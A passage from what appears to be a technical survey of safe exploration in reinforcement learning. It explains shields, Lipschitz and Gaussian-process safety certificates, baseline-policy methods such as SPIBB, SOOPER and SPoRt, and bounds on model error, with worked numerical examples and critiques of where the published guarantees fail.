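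Pessimism didn't always make the final policy safer. In a test where an aircraft must avoid another one that changes height at random, pessimistic shields with the standard settings led to final policies that were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route and flies it often. The intervals along that route become narrow, which makes it look safer than alternatives with little data, and the shield then forces the agent to stay on it. The optimistic shields let the agent explore more widely because they treated nearly every action as safe at first and blocked an action only once experience suggested it was unsafe.

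How often the program updates the shield also matters, and no setting was best in every environment. The table gives the average reward of the final policy, with the share of unsafe episodes in brackets. In "antlion", an ant has to get past a predator.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.94 (12.9%) | −10.74 (9.7%) | −2.32 (0.0%) |
| 1,000 | 14.89 (8.3%) | 5.27 (4.5%) | 8.27 (3.9%) |
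| 2,000 | 14.72 (7.0%) | 6.06 (4.0%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

Repeated updates also weaken any statistical guarantee, because their error probabilities add up. One of the estimators that Brorholt and colleagues tested gives intervals with 90% confidence each time, so after nine updates from new data, the guaranteed confidence that all nine models were correct is only 10%. Ashok and colleagues also recompute their estimates as data arrive, but they give the first computation half of the total error probability, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, so the sum never exceeds the total. In the model with 20,000 transitions, the tenth computation would need about 50% more samples than a single computation with the full error probability.

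## Assuming that similar situations behave alike

An agent at the border of its safe region has to judge whether a new state is safe before visiting it. Interval estimates made separately for each transition don't help with this. If engineers assume that similar situations behave alike, the agent can use measurements from states it has visited to bound what can happen in the new one.

### How far one measurement reaches

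Suppose a robot is crossing a frozen lake and needs ice at least 10 cm thick. It measures 16 cm where it stands. If the thickness changes by at most 1 cm per metre, the ice 4 metres away is at least 12 cm thick, so the robot can go there. In general, let $v$ be the measured value, $h$ the lowest acceptable value and $L$ the most that the value can change per unit of distance. A state at distance $d$ is safe if

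$$v-L\,d\;\ge\;h .$$

Mathematicians call a function with such a limit Lipschitz continuous, and $L$ its Lipschitz constant. On the lake, the certificate reaches 6 metres. The robot can then measure again from a new position and extend the safe area.

Suppose the true $L$ is 2 cm per metre, twice the assumed value. The ice 6 metres away may be only 4 cm thick, and the first measurement guarantees safety only within 3 metres. Three quarters of the area the robot considers safe has no valid guarantee. A robot that takes short steps may notice the mistake, because a reading of 14 cm after one metre would contradict the assumed limit. But if each reading can be off by 1 cm, the same two readings are consistent with that limit. A robot that walks straight to the 6-metre mark may fall through before it takes a second reading.

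Too large an $L$ is safe but can stop the robot from moving. With $L$ set to 8 cm per metre, the certificate reaches only 75 cm, so a robot that moves in one-metre steps has to stay where it is.

### Expanding the safe area and keeping a way back

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduces SafeMDP, an exploration algorithm built on this certificate. The agent knows which state each action leads to, with no randomness, but it doesn't know the safety measure and can observe it only with noise. It starts in a small set of states known to be safe, among which it can move freely.

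Because of the noise, the agent replaces $v$ with a lower limit. It gets this from a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. An engineer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two states are correlated, which usually falls with distance. From the measurements so far, the agent can then compute an estimate $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ for every state, including those it has never visited. The confidence band runs from $\mu(s)-\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(s)$ to $\mu(s)+\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(s)$, and the agent keeps the tightest limits found so far. It then repeats these steps:

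1. Mark every state that the certificate shows to be safe, using the lower limits of states already in the safe set.
2. Add a marked state to the safe set only if the agent can reach it in one move from the set and can get back through marked states.
3. Find the states in the safe set where a good measurement could certify a new state.
4. Go to the one with the widest band by the shortest safe path, and measure there.

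The agent stops when no such state is left or when all their bands are narrower than a chosen accuracy. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it never visits an unsafe state, and that after finitely many measurements it has found everything it could safely reach at that accuracy. This covers the whole run, but only if the band contains the true values everywhere. To ensure that, they set

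$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements can give about the function. $B$ is a known bound on the function's size in the norm that belongs to the kernel, called the RKHS norm (for "reproducing kernel Hilbert space"). Functions that vary more sharply have a larger norm.

The formula gives very wide bands. With 100 measurements, $\delta=0.05$ and a $\gamma_t$ of only 10, the band extends about 1,150 standard deviations each way. If the standard deviation were 1 cm, the band would extend more than 11 metres each way.

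The experiment used height maps of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into cells of one square metre. A simulated rover had to avoid climbing slopes steeper than 30 degrees, and Turchetta and colleagues set the safety threshold at 25 degrees, or a climb of 47 cm per cell. A band of 11 metres would be useless for this, so they fixed $\beta$ at 2, which by their formula is 1.4 standard deviations. They write that this aims at safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run. They also tuned the kernel, because with more cautious settings the agent couldn't generalise from one cell to the next.

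Within 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe climb. The terrain included a crater that the rover could enter without breaking the slope limit but could not leave, so the slope check alone wouldn't keep it out. A version that didn't check for a way back soon got stuck, and one that ignored the slope limit eventually attempted an unsafe climb, as did random exploration. Both checks were therefore needed, but the theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because the confidence band was far narrower than the proof requires.

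### Learning the dynamics inside a certified region

SafeMDP assumes that the agent knows where its actions lead. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption for systems with continuous states, such as a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. If the pendulum leans too far, the motor is too weak to bring it back. A policy's region of attraction is the set of states from which the policy brings the pendulum back upright, and safety means never leaving that region.

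To certify part of the region, they use a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. A mechanical system's energy is often a good candidate. If every step from every state with $v(x)\le c$ lowers $v$, the system can't leave that set and eventually reaches the target. The agent has only a GP model of the dynamics, so it computes an upper limit $u(x)$ on the value of $v$ after the next step. It checks a grid of states, with no state further than $\tau$ from a grid point, and requires

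$$u(x)\;<\;v(x)-L_{\Delta v}\,\tau$$

at each of them. The constant $L_{\Delta v}$ combines the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the policy and $v$, and the last term covers the states between grid points. If all three constants are 1, then $L_{\Delta v}$ is 3, and with $\tau=0.01$ the upper limit must be more than 0.03 below the current value. No state where $v$ is already below 0.03 can pass, so the guarantee close to the target has to come from the initial policy.

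Berkenkamp and colleagues assume a good deal:

- The dynamics are deterministic, and the agent observes the full state.
- Part of the dynamics is known in advance from physics, and the agent learns only the error of that model.
- The dynamics and the policies are Lipschitz continuous with known constants.
- With high probability, the confidence band contains the true dynamics for all states and actions at all times. A known bound on the error's RKHS norm, together with a limit on the measurement noise, ensures this.
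- Somebody supplies a suitable Lyapunov function.
- Somebody supplies an initial policy that is safe in a small region around the target.
- For the result on exploration, the agent can get to any state in the certified region where it wants to take a measurement.

Under these assumptions, with high probability the certified region always lies inside the true one, and collecting data never takes the system out of it. The certified region eventually grows as large as it would for an agent that knew the next value of $v$ to within a chosen accuracy inside its safe set.

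The experiment used a simulated pendulum, and the known part of the model underestimated its mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. Here too $\beta$ was fixed at 2, which gives a guarantee for each state separately rather than for all of them at once.

The grid also limits the method to small systems. With $\tau=0.01$ and state variables between −1 and 1, about 40,000 grid points are enough for two variables, but four variables need about 26 billion.

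### Analogies between random transitions

In the two methods above, only the measurements are random. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* allows random transitions with unknown probabilities. Its example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope close to the ground before crossing between two buildings. The agent receives a list of analogies. For two state-action pairs $(s,a)$ and $(\tilde s,\tilde a)$, the list contains a function $\alpha$ that matches each next state $s'$ to its counterpart, and a number $\Delta$ such that

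$$\sum_{s'}\big|T(s,a,s')-T(\tilde s,\tilde a,\alpha(s'))\big|\;\le\;\Delta .$$

If $\Delta$ is zero, a step on the low rope has exactly the same chances as the corresponding step on the high one.

The agent also knows a minimum transition probability $p_{\min}$, so an analogy with an error $\Delta$ below $p_{\min}$ transfers the transition graph exactly. Suppose $p_{\min}$ is 5% and $\Delta$ is 1%. If a step never leads to a fall on the low rope, its chance of a fall on the high rope is at most 1%. Every possible transition has a probability of at least 5%, so that chance must be zero. As in the test of *Short*, 59 tries without a fall are enough for 95% confidence, but here falls during the test do no harm.

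A wrong analogy influences the agent as much as a correct one. If wind at the top of the buildings causes a fall on 5% of steps, the agent will still classify the high rope as perfectly safe, although its chance of falling within 20 steps would be 64%.

The algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), plans an optimistic route to high reward but follows it only once it has shown that the route is safe. Until then, it takes actions in its safe set that are analogous to the ones it still has to check. Besides the analogies and $p_{\min}$, ASE must be given the set of immediately dangerous actions and an initial safe set in which it can move freely. The time to travel between safe states must not grow exponentially with the size of the MDP. Finally, whenever a safe action leads out of the current set, there must be a safe way back on which every step has an analogy inside the set with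 $\Delta\le p_{\min}/4$.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. It also makes at most a polynomial number of mistakes compared with the best policy that keeps a safe way back. The polynomial is large. For 100 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.1, the formula gives about 500 million tries of each action, ignoring constant factors. The theorem isn't meant to give a tight bound, and the experiments used more practical settings.

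There were two test environments. One was a grid with five islands surrounded by dangerous states, where the agent had to jump between islands. The other was a platform game in which a bad jump could doom the agent. The table gives the average number of unsafe states reached:

| Algorithm | Islands | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max | 5,016 | 542 |
| Partly random exploration | 915 | 768 |
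| ASE and other algorithms restricted to the safe set | 0 | 0 |

MBIE and R-Max are standard learning algorithms with PAC-MDP guarantees. All the algorithms in the table could use the analogies, so the difference came from the restriction to the safe set. Among the restricted algorithms, ASE took far fewer suboptimal steps because it checked only the actions on promising routes. The researchers wrote the analogies themselves for environments they had built, for instance treating places with the same surface as alike. The tests therefore do not show how easily an engineer could write correct analogies for a real robot.

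### Actions with the same requirements everywhere

Classical planning, in which every action has a single outcome, often uses a simpler kind of similarity. A state is a list of variables with their values. Each action has preconditions, which are the values certain variables must have for it to work, and effects, which are the values it sets. An action's preconditions and effects are the same in every state, so it works in any state that meets its preconditions.

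*Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) uses the assumption that similar situations behave alike to plan without being given the actions' preconditions and effects. The planner has only records of successful plans. It takes an action's preconditions to be all the variable values that were present every time the action was used, and its effects to be all the changes observed. An effect can stay hidden if the variable already had the new value every time. That value is then a learned precondition, so the planner uses the action only where the hidden effect changes nothing.

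In one example, a truck moves a package between places A, B and C. In the first record, the truck drives from A to B while the package is at B. The planner therefore treats the package being at B as a requirement for this drive. It drops the requirement once another record shows the same drive with the package elsewhere.

Any plan it finds is certain to work, even after a single record. But it may find no plan for a solvable problem, for example if that problem needs an action that no record contains. Let $|A|$ be the number of actions, $|X|$ the number of variables and $k$ the largest number of values a variable can have. Stern and Juba prove that

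$$m\;\ge\;\frac{2\ln k\;|A|}{\varepsilon}\Big(|X|+\log_2\frac{2|A|}{\delta}\Big)$$

records are enough to solve a new problem with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$. The new problem must come from the same source as the records. For the truck, with 12 actions and both error parameters at 0.05, this is about 7,300 records. For 100 actions and 50 variables with four values each, it is about 340,000, although there are about $10^{30}$ states.

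The method needs so few records because it assumes that a precondition can only require a variable to have one fixed value. Suppose a truck can't cross the bridge between A and B while carrying a package. If the records show the truck crossing once with the package at B and once with the package at C, the planner treats the package's position as irrelevant and may send the loaded truck over the bridge. The safety guarantee doesn't hold here because the real precondition, that the package is anywhere but on the truck, allows more than one value.

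### Where the smoothness constant comes from

Measurements can show that an assumed $L$ is too small, but never that it is large enough. No matter how many holes the robot drills in the ice, it could miss a narrow crack between them. $L$ therefore has to come from another source, and the same is true of the kernel and the norm bound $B$.

In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) examined how researchers handle this in practice with SafeOpt, the algorithm that SafeMDP extends, which tunes a controller by trying only settings it classifies as safe. To their knowledge, all earlier implementations replaced the theoretical value of $\beta$ with a constant, usually 2, and so lost the guarantee. A newer formula gives usable bands but still requires $B$, and they conclude that engineers can't currently derive a bound on $B$ from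 what they typically know about a system. In their simulations, both the constant $\beta$ and an invalid $B$ led to violations.

The alternative, LoSBO, relies only on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement noise for safety, and uses the GP only to choose which safe setting to try next. An engineer may be able to derive a Lipschitz constant from physics or a detailed simulation, which makes it a better assumption than a norm bound, but the guarantee no longer holds if the value is wrong. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) applies LoSBO to a safety-critical vehicle control problem.

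*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates $B$ from data. Its algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements and sets $B$ to about the 80th largest of their norms, or higher. If the true function is like one more draw from the same distribution, its norm will exceed this value less than 10% of the time. With the paper's settings, the theorem guarantees a safe run with probability of about 89%, at 99% confidence.

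In a test with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when the assumed norm was 1, and failed to find the best setting when it was 25. The new algorithm found the best setting without trying an unsafe one. It also tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 iterations without an unsafe trial. But Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the true distribution of real-world functions, so their assumption amounts to a prior belief about the unknown function, based on a guess about what typical functions look like instead of a guess about the norm.

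They also point out that functions tend to be least smooth near unsafe areas. For example, suppose a system's distance from its target is multiplied by a number $a$ at every step. After 100,000 steps, a distance of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if $a=0.9999$ but grows to about 22,000 if $a=1.0001$. A constant estimated well inside the safe area can therefore be much too small at the edge of that area.

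Work from 2026 mostly keeps the same assumptions about the kernel and the norm bound. Vignola and colleagues assume the kernel is known. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) allows more kinds of measurement noise, but its safe-control test simply sets $B$ to 1. According to *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026), engineers typically choose the kernel settings that best explain the data, then hold them fixed while computing safety bounds. These bounds don't account for any error in the settings.

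*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) measured how much the choice of kernel matters on a simple system with two state variables. Kernels from the widely used squared-exponential family explained about 91% of the variance, but their confidence bands contained only about 34% of the true values. A rougher kernel, Matérn-5/2, predicted less accurately, but its bands contained 74.5%. The most accurate kernel came from the squared-exponential family, so choosing by accuracy would have given bands that missed about two thirds of the true values.

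## Starting from a policy known to be safe

Transition graphs, probability intervals and smoothness constants all describe the environment. Engineers who can't supply such a description may still have a policy that works, called a baseline, such as a controller that has run a plant for years. For the robot with two routes, always taking *Long* is a baseline. A baseline solves the problem of the first action, because the agent can start by following it. Deviating from the baseline is harder, because its record contains no information about actions it never took.

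### Exploring only where there is a way back

A novice learning to fly a model helicopter stays so low that switching off the motor would still land it safely. Moldovan and Abbeel turn this habit into a definition. Their agent has a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible dynamics. It follows an exploration policy $\pi_o$ until somebody recalls it at a random time $K$, and then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is safe at level $\ell$ if there is a return policy for which

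$$\mathbb E_{M}\Big[\Pr\nolimits_M\big(\pi_r \text{ leads from } s_K \text{ back to the home state}\big)\Big]\;\ge\;\ell ,$$

where $M$ stands for dynamics drawn from the belief and $s_K$ is the agent's state at the recall.

The definition requires one return policy for all possible dynamics. Suppose the agent drops into a cellar with two exits. One leads home and the other into a pit, and the agent considers both arrangements equally likely. A way home exists in either arrangement, but any return policy has only a 50% chance of leading the agent home.

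Planning with average probabilities is also a mistake. Suppose the cellar has a single door, which is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. Averaged over the two cases, each push has a 50% chance of opening it. A planner that used this average for every push would calculate a 99.9% chance of getting out within ten pushes. But a locked door stays locked however often it is pushed, so the true chance is 50%.

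Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any safe exploration policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case. Planning a return is easy in any one known environment, but finding a single policy that works in all the possible environments can be very hard. Suppose we have a list of conditions such as "$x_1$ is true or $x_3$ is false". Finding values for the variables that meet every condition is a standard NP-hard problem. We can turn it into a corridor with one room per variable, where the agent must choose "true" or "false" in each room. There is one possible environment for each condition, and all are equally likely. The agent gets home as soon as one of its choices meets its environment's condition, and it falls into a pit at the end of the corridor if none does. Until it gets home, it sees the same rooms in every environment, so its return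 policy amounts to one set of values. The policy is certain to succeed only if those values meet every condition.

Their approximation does use the average transition probabilities $\bar T$, but it charges the agent for uncertainty. Each action costs

$$\sum_{s'}\mathbb E\big[\max\big(0,\;\bar T(s,a,s')-T(s,a,s')\big)\big].$$

The chance of getting home in the average model, minus the expected total penalty, is a lower bound on the true chance. The planner first solves an ordinary MDP to find the return policy with the highest bound. It then solves a constrained MDP to find the exploration policy that is expected to yield the most new information and reward while keeping the bound at $\ell$ or higher.

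If the door is unlocked with probability 80%, each push carries a penalty of 0.32. The average model predicts 1.25 pushes, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the lower bound on the chance of success is 60%. The method therefore treats the chance of failure as 40%, twice the original 20%. Moldovan and Abbeel saw the same factor of two in a grid test, where the agent took a step with an 80% chance of return only if $\ell$ was 0.6 or lower.

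They also simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km map of Mars. It could drive down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. Without a safety constraint, it soon got stuck in a crater, and over 15,000 steps it reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map by 3,214 units. The reduction was 7,680 units with $\ell=0.98$ and 35,975 with $\ell=0.70$. In this terrain, both constrained rovers learned more than the unconstrained one, which learned almost nothing once it was stuck.

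The algorithm replans after every step and treats the current state as the new home, so the 98% applies to each plan separately. Ten plans that each carried the full 2% risk of being unable to return could leave only an 82% chance of getting back to the original start. The definition also allows damage along the way, so a drone that breaks a window and flies home still meets it. To address this, engineers can add a separate limit on leaving a set of safe states and actions.

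### Changing the baseline only where the data suffice

Sometimes the agent can't explore at all and has only a log of what the baseline did. Safe policy improvement methods try to compute a better policy from the log without risking a much worse one. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (Scholl, Dietrich et al., 2022) compares nine algorithms for learning from such logs. One of them, SPIBB, gives an action the same probability as the baseline did in any state where the log contains that action fewer than a threshold number of times. It redistributes only the remaining probability among the other actions, favouring those that look best.

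Here is an example for one state, with a threshold of 10:

| Action | Baseline takes it | Times in the log | Average return in the log | New policy takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 72 | 5 | 0% |
| B | 20% | 20 | 6 | 90% |
| C | 10% | 8 | 9 | 10% |

A learner that relied on the averages alone would always take C and expect a return of 9. If C went unusually well in those eight tries and its true average return is 2, the learner will average only 2. The SPIBB policy takes C as often as the baseline does, so an error about C affects both policies equally. If the other estimates are correct, the new policy improves on the baseline by $0.7\times(6-5)=0.7$. But if B is really worth 4.5, the new policy is worse than the baseline by 0.35, so the threshold must be high enough to make such errors unlikely.

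A theorem by Scholl and colleagues shows how high. Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times the log contains action $a$ in state $s$, and let

$$e(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\ln\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}} .$$

The theorem has two conditions. In every state, the changes to the baseline $\pi_b$, weighted by $e$, must add up to at most $\varepsilon$. The new policy must also choose actions whose average logged return is at least as high as that of the baseline's actions. Then, if the logged returns are independent, with probability at least $1-\delta$

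$$V^{\pi}(s)\;\ge\;V^{\pi_b}(s)-\frac{\varepsilon\,G}{1-\gamma}\qquad\text{for every state } s,$$

where $G$ is the largest possible size of a return.

Under the threshold rule, the changes to the action probabilities in a state add up to at most 2, and they affect only actions with enough data. So $\varepsilon$ is at most twice the error term at the threshold. With 50 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95, 95% confidence and a threshold of 10, the bound allows a loss of about $54\,G$. That bound is useless, because two returns can't differ by more than $2G$. To limit the loss to a tenth of $G$, the threshold would have to be about 2.9 million.

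A later version, Soft-SPIBB, drops the threshold and lets the policy change every action a little, with larger changes where there are more data. Its published safety proof assumed that uncertainty hardly grows from one step to the next, with the average error term after a step at most $\kappa$ times the current one, where $\kappa<1/\gamma$. Scholl and colleagues show that this assumption fails in a simple case. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability and appears 100 times in the log. Each state then has about 50 visits, so its error term is about 1.41 times as large as the action's. With a discount factor of 0.95, the factor must be below 1.053. On randomly generated MDPs, they found no case with a discount factor above 0.6 in which the assumption held everywhere. Two other publications had meanwhile repeated the claim that Soft-SPIBB is provably safe.

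The corrected algorithm adds the theorem's condition on logged returns as a constraint. In tests with 10,000 trials per setting, it did almost as well as the flawed version. But these tests don't demonstrate the guarantee, because the researchers selected the best-performing parameters, which for the corrected algorithm included $\delta=1$. At that value, the theorem guarantees nothing, since it holds with probability at least zero. The tests did show that in the worst 1% of trials with small logs, the algorithms that stayed close to the baseline did much better than a learner that relied on its estimates.

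"Safe" here means only that the new policy earns at least about as much reward as the baseline. Suppose the baseline takes *Short* on one trip in ten, so it has a 0.2% risk of falling per trip, and the log is long enough to estimate both returns well. The improved policy always takes *Short*, because that route earns 9.8 instead of 4. This counts as a safe improvement even though the robot falls ten times as often.

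### A backup plan with known dynamics

An agent can also keep the baseline policy unchanged as a backup. In model predictive shielding, the learner proposes an action, and a program simulates taking that action and then following a backup policy, such as braking. If the simulation ends in a safe resting state, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it follows the backup policy, which is known to work from the current state because the previous check succeeded.

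For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. Suppose an obstacle is 12.5 metres ahead and the program checks every tenth of a second, during which the car travels 1 metre. The program lets the car continue for two steps, until the obstacle is 10.5 metres away. A third step would leave 9.5 metres, which is too short to stop in, so the car brakes and stops half a metre from the obstacle.

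The backup policy doesn't have to be safe everywhere, since the program checks whether it works from each new state. This check requires known dynamics, including how any obstacles move.

Braking keeps the car safe but leaves it in front of the obstacle. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) adds a planner. When the check rejects an action, the planner searches five steps ahead for routes on which the backup policy could keep the agent safe from every state. It picks the one with the most reward, including the learner's estimate of reward after the fifth step. If it finds none, the agent brakes as before.

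The tests used eight simulated environments with moving obstacles. The program overrode the learner about 21 times per episode on average, compared with about 90 for ordinary model predictive shielding. In one environment, the goal lay behind two rotating walls with small openings. The agent with the planner scored 13.0 there, while the one that could only brake scored −0.9 and rarely got past the first wall.

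Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee requires a perfect deterministic model, although other researchers have extended the ordinary version to random dynamics. Each search took about 0.4 seconds, during which the car in the example would travel 4 metres. The code was unoptimised, so faster versions are likely, but a real car's check would have to allow for the delay.

### A prior policy and learned dynamics

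Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a standby policy without knowing the dynamics. Their algorithm, SOOPER, works on constrained MDPs with continuous states and a limit $d$ on expected discounted cost. It fits a model to the data so far and uses it to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected cost of taking action $a$ and then following the prior policy. The estimate includes a penalty for the model's uncertainty, which makes it an upper bound if the confidence band is valid. At step $t$, the agent may take its own action only if

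$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)\;<\;d ,$$

where $c_k$ is the cost at step $k$. Otherwise the prior policy acts.

The agent trains in its learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the prior policy would have to take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would still have collected. This gives it a reason to look for behaviour that collects more reward without triggering the takeover. A bonus for visiting uncertain states leads it to gather data there, and as the uncertainty shrinks, the safety check allows more actions.

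The theorem about safety assumes the following:

- The dynamics are a fixed function plus independent Gaussian noise.
- The dynamics, rewards, costs and model uncertainty are Lipschitz continuous with known constants, and the dynamics have a known norm bound like the one for Gaussian processes.
- The confidence band contains the true dynamics throughout learning, with high probability.
- The prior policy meets the cost limit under all dynamics that fit the initial knowledge. From every state, its expected cost is also no higher than that of the best policy that meets the limit.

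The last assumption is very strong, because it covers states that the prior policy would never visit by itself. Always taking *Long* is safe from the start state, but that policy doesn't specify what the robot should do halfway across the rough ground.

The theorem states that under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within $d$ in every episode of learning. A second theorem states that the average reward lost per episode, compared with the best safe policy, goes to zero.

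The safety theorem appears to be too strong when costs are random, because the check counts only costs that have already occurred. In the earlier chain of four steps, action B causes an accident with probability 0.1 and action A is harmless. Suppose an accident costs 1, the limit is 0.11, the prior policy always takes A and the model is almost perfect. Taking B once has an expected cost of 0.1, so the check allows it. If there is no accident, the recorded cost is still zero, and the check allows B again. An agent that always proposes B therefore has an expected cost of about 0.34, three times the limit. Such cases can also arise with Gaussian noise, which may occasionally push a drone into a wall. The problem would disappear if the dynamics had no noise, because the expected and actual costs would be the same. The shield that carries its remaining budget also avoids it.

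Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in simulators with altered dynamics, then continued learning with the correct dynamics on five tasks. SOOPER kept the average cost within the limit throughout all five, and no competing algorithm that also met the limit achieved clearly higher reward. SOOPER also stayed within the limit when the agent saw only small greyscale images, and when the prior policy came from a log of 2 million transitions. These versions used a group of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much their predictions differed, so nothing guaranteed that the confidence band was valid.

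In the most convincing test, a real remote-controlled car making 60 control decisions per second had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. In five repetitions, the car roughly doubled its reward while its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training.

### How far a new policy may depart from a safe one

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, give a bound that needs no model of the dynamics. Suppose the baseline violates the safety requirement with probability at most $\varepsilon_b$ over $T$ steps. If the new policy never makes any action more than $\alpha$ times as likely as the baseline does, its own probability of a violation is at most

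$$\varepsilon_b\,\alpha^{T}.$$

The probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Changing the policy multiplies each action probability by at most $\alpha$ and does not affect the transition probabilities. Each run that ends in a violation therefore becomes at most $\alpha^T$ times as likely, so the total probability of a violation is also at most $\alpha^T$ times as large.

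For a single decision, the bound can be exact. If the baseline takes *Short* on 10% of trips, its risk is 0.2%. A new policy that takes *Short* on 50% of trips has $\alpha=5$ and a bound of 1%, which is its true risk. But if the baseline always takes *Long*, the new policy can't take *Short* at all, since no multiple of zero is positive. The baseline's record still applies to the new policy because the new policy only does things that the baseline sometimes does.

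Over many steps, the bound soon becomes useless. The table starts from a baseline risk of 0.9%, the value that Cloete and colleagues established for their own baseline:

| Steps | $\alpha=1.01$ | $\alpha=1.1$ | $\alpha=1.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 8.4% |
| 21 | 1.1% | 6.7% | 98% |
| 50 | 1.5% | no limit | no limit |
| 100 | 2.4% | no limit | no limit |
| 500 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

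To keep the bound below 5% over 1,000 steps, no action may become more than 0.17% likelier than before.

The test environment was a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit while avoiding a hazard. Cloete and colleagues kept the number of steps low by making the robot decide ten times less often than usual. Once the baseline was trained and its runs took about 14 steps on average, they also cut the maximum from 100 steps to 21. With $\alpha=1.12$, the bound on the risk rose from 0.9% to about 10%, and the robot reached the goal only 2% faster. The bound was far too pessimistic when they trained the policy under the restriction. It stopped giving any information at $\alpha=1.25$, but tests of 1,000 runs put the policy's risk below 2.5% even at $\alpha=100$. A policy trained without the restriction and limited only afterwards steered through the hazard at $\alpha=100$, so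 the bound doesn't show which policies it is too pessimistic for.

### How anyone knows that the baseline is safe

The 0.9% bound came from about 10,000 simulated runs of the baseline, at a confidence of 99.99999%. If none of them had failed, the bound would have been about 0.16%, so the reported value implies roughly 45 failures, by collision or by missing the time limit. Certifying the baseline this way on a real robot would have caused the kind of accidents it was meant to prevent. A lower confidence would need fewer runs, but showing that a risk is small still takes hundreds.

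Wendl and colleagues obtained most of their prior policies from simulators, so the safety of those policies depends on how closely the simulator matches reality. Their theory allows for a difference between the two if its limit is known, but someone has to establish that limit. A long operating record is better evidence that a policy is safe, as long as the policy keeps doing the same job.

A policy known to be safe at one task may have to do a different task when it serves as a standby for a learner. Suppose engineers have tested a drone's landing routine 299 times from a steady hover without a crash, so they are 95% confident that its risk of crashing is below 1%. If a learner then hands over the drone in a steep dive, those tests are no evidence that the routine will land it. To get the same bound for 1,000 kinds of handover, the engineers would need 299,000 landings without a crash, many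 from dangerous positions. Even then, about 50 of the bounds could be wrong, because each has only 95% confidence.

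## When the model is wrong or the state cannot be seen

A safety proof about a model applies to a real drone only as far as the model matches the drone. If the model's transition probabilities are slightly wrong, a short calculation shows how much of the guarantee remains. A feature missing from the model is harder to allow for, and an agent that can't see its state faces difficulties even with a perfect model.

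### How small errors add up

To measure the error, let $T$ be the real transition probabilities and $\hat T$ those in the model. The total variation distance between them, for one state and action, is

$$\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big|T(s,a,s')-\hat T(s,a,s')\big| .$$

If *Short* ends in a fall 3% of the time and the model has 2%, the distance is 0.01.

Suppose the distance is at most $\eta$ for every state and action. Imagine running the model and the real environment side by side, from the same start and with the same policy. We can draw the two next states jointly so that they differ with probability at most $\eta$. As long as the two runs agree, the policy has the same history in both and takes the same action. They therefore agree for all $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\eta)^H$, and in that case either both contain an accident or neither does. It follows that

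$$\big|\Pr\nolimits_{\text{real}}(\text{accident within } H)-\Pr\nolimits_{\text{model}}(\text{accident within } H)\big|\;\le\;1-(1-\eta)^H\;\le\;H\eta .$$

With an error of 0.001 and 100 steps, $H\eta$ is 10 percentage points, so if the computed risk is 1%, the true risk is at most 11%. The middle expression gives a slightly lower limit of 10.5%.

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves a more general form of this bound and shows that no smaller one holds in every case. Its example compares a state that never leads to an accident with one that leads to an accident with probability $\eta$ at each step. After $H$ steps, the two risks differ by exactly $1-(1-\eta)^H$.

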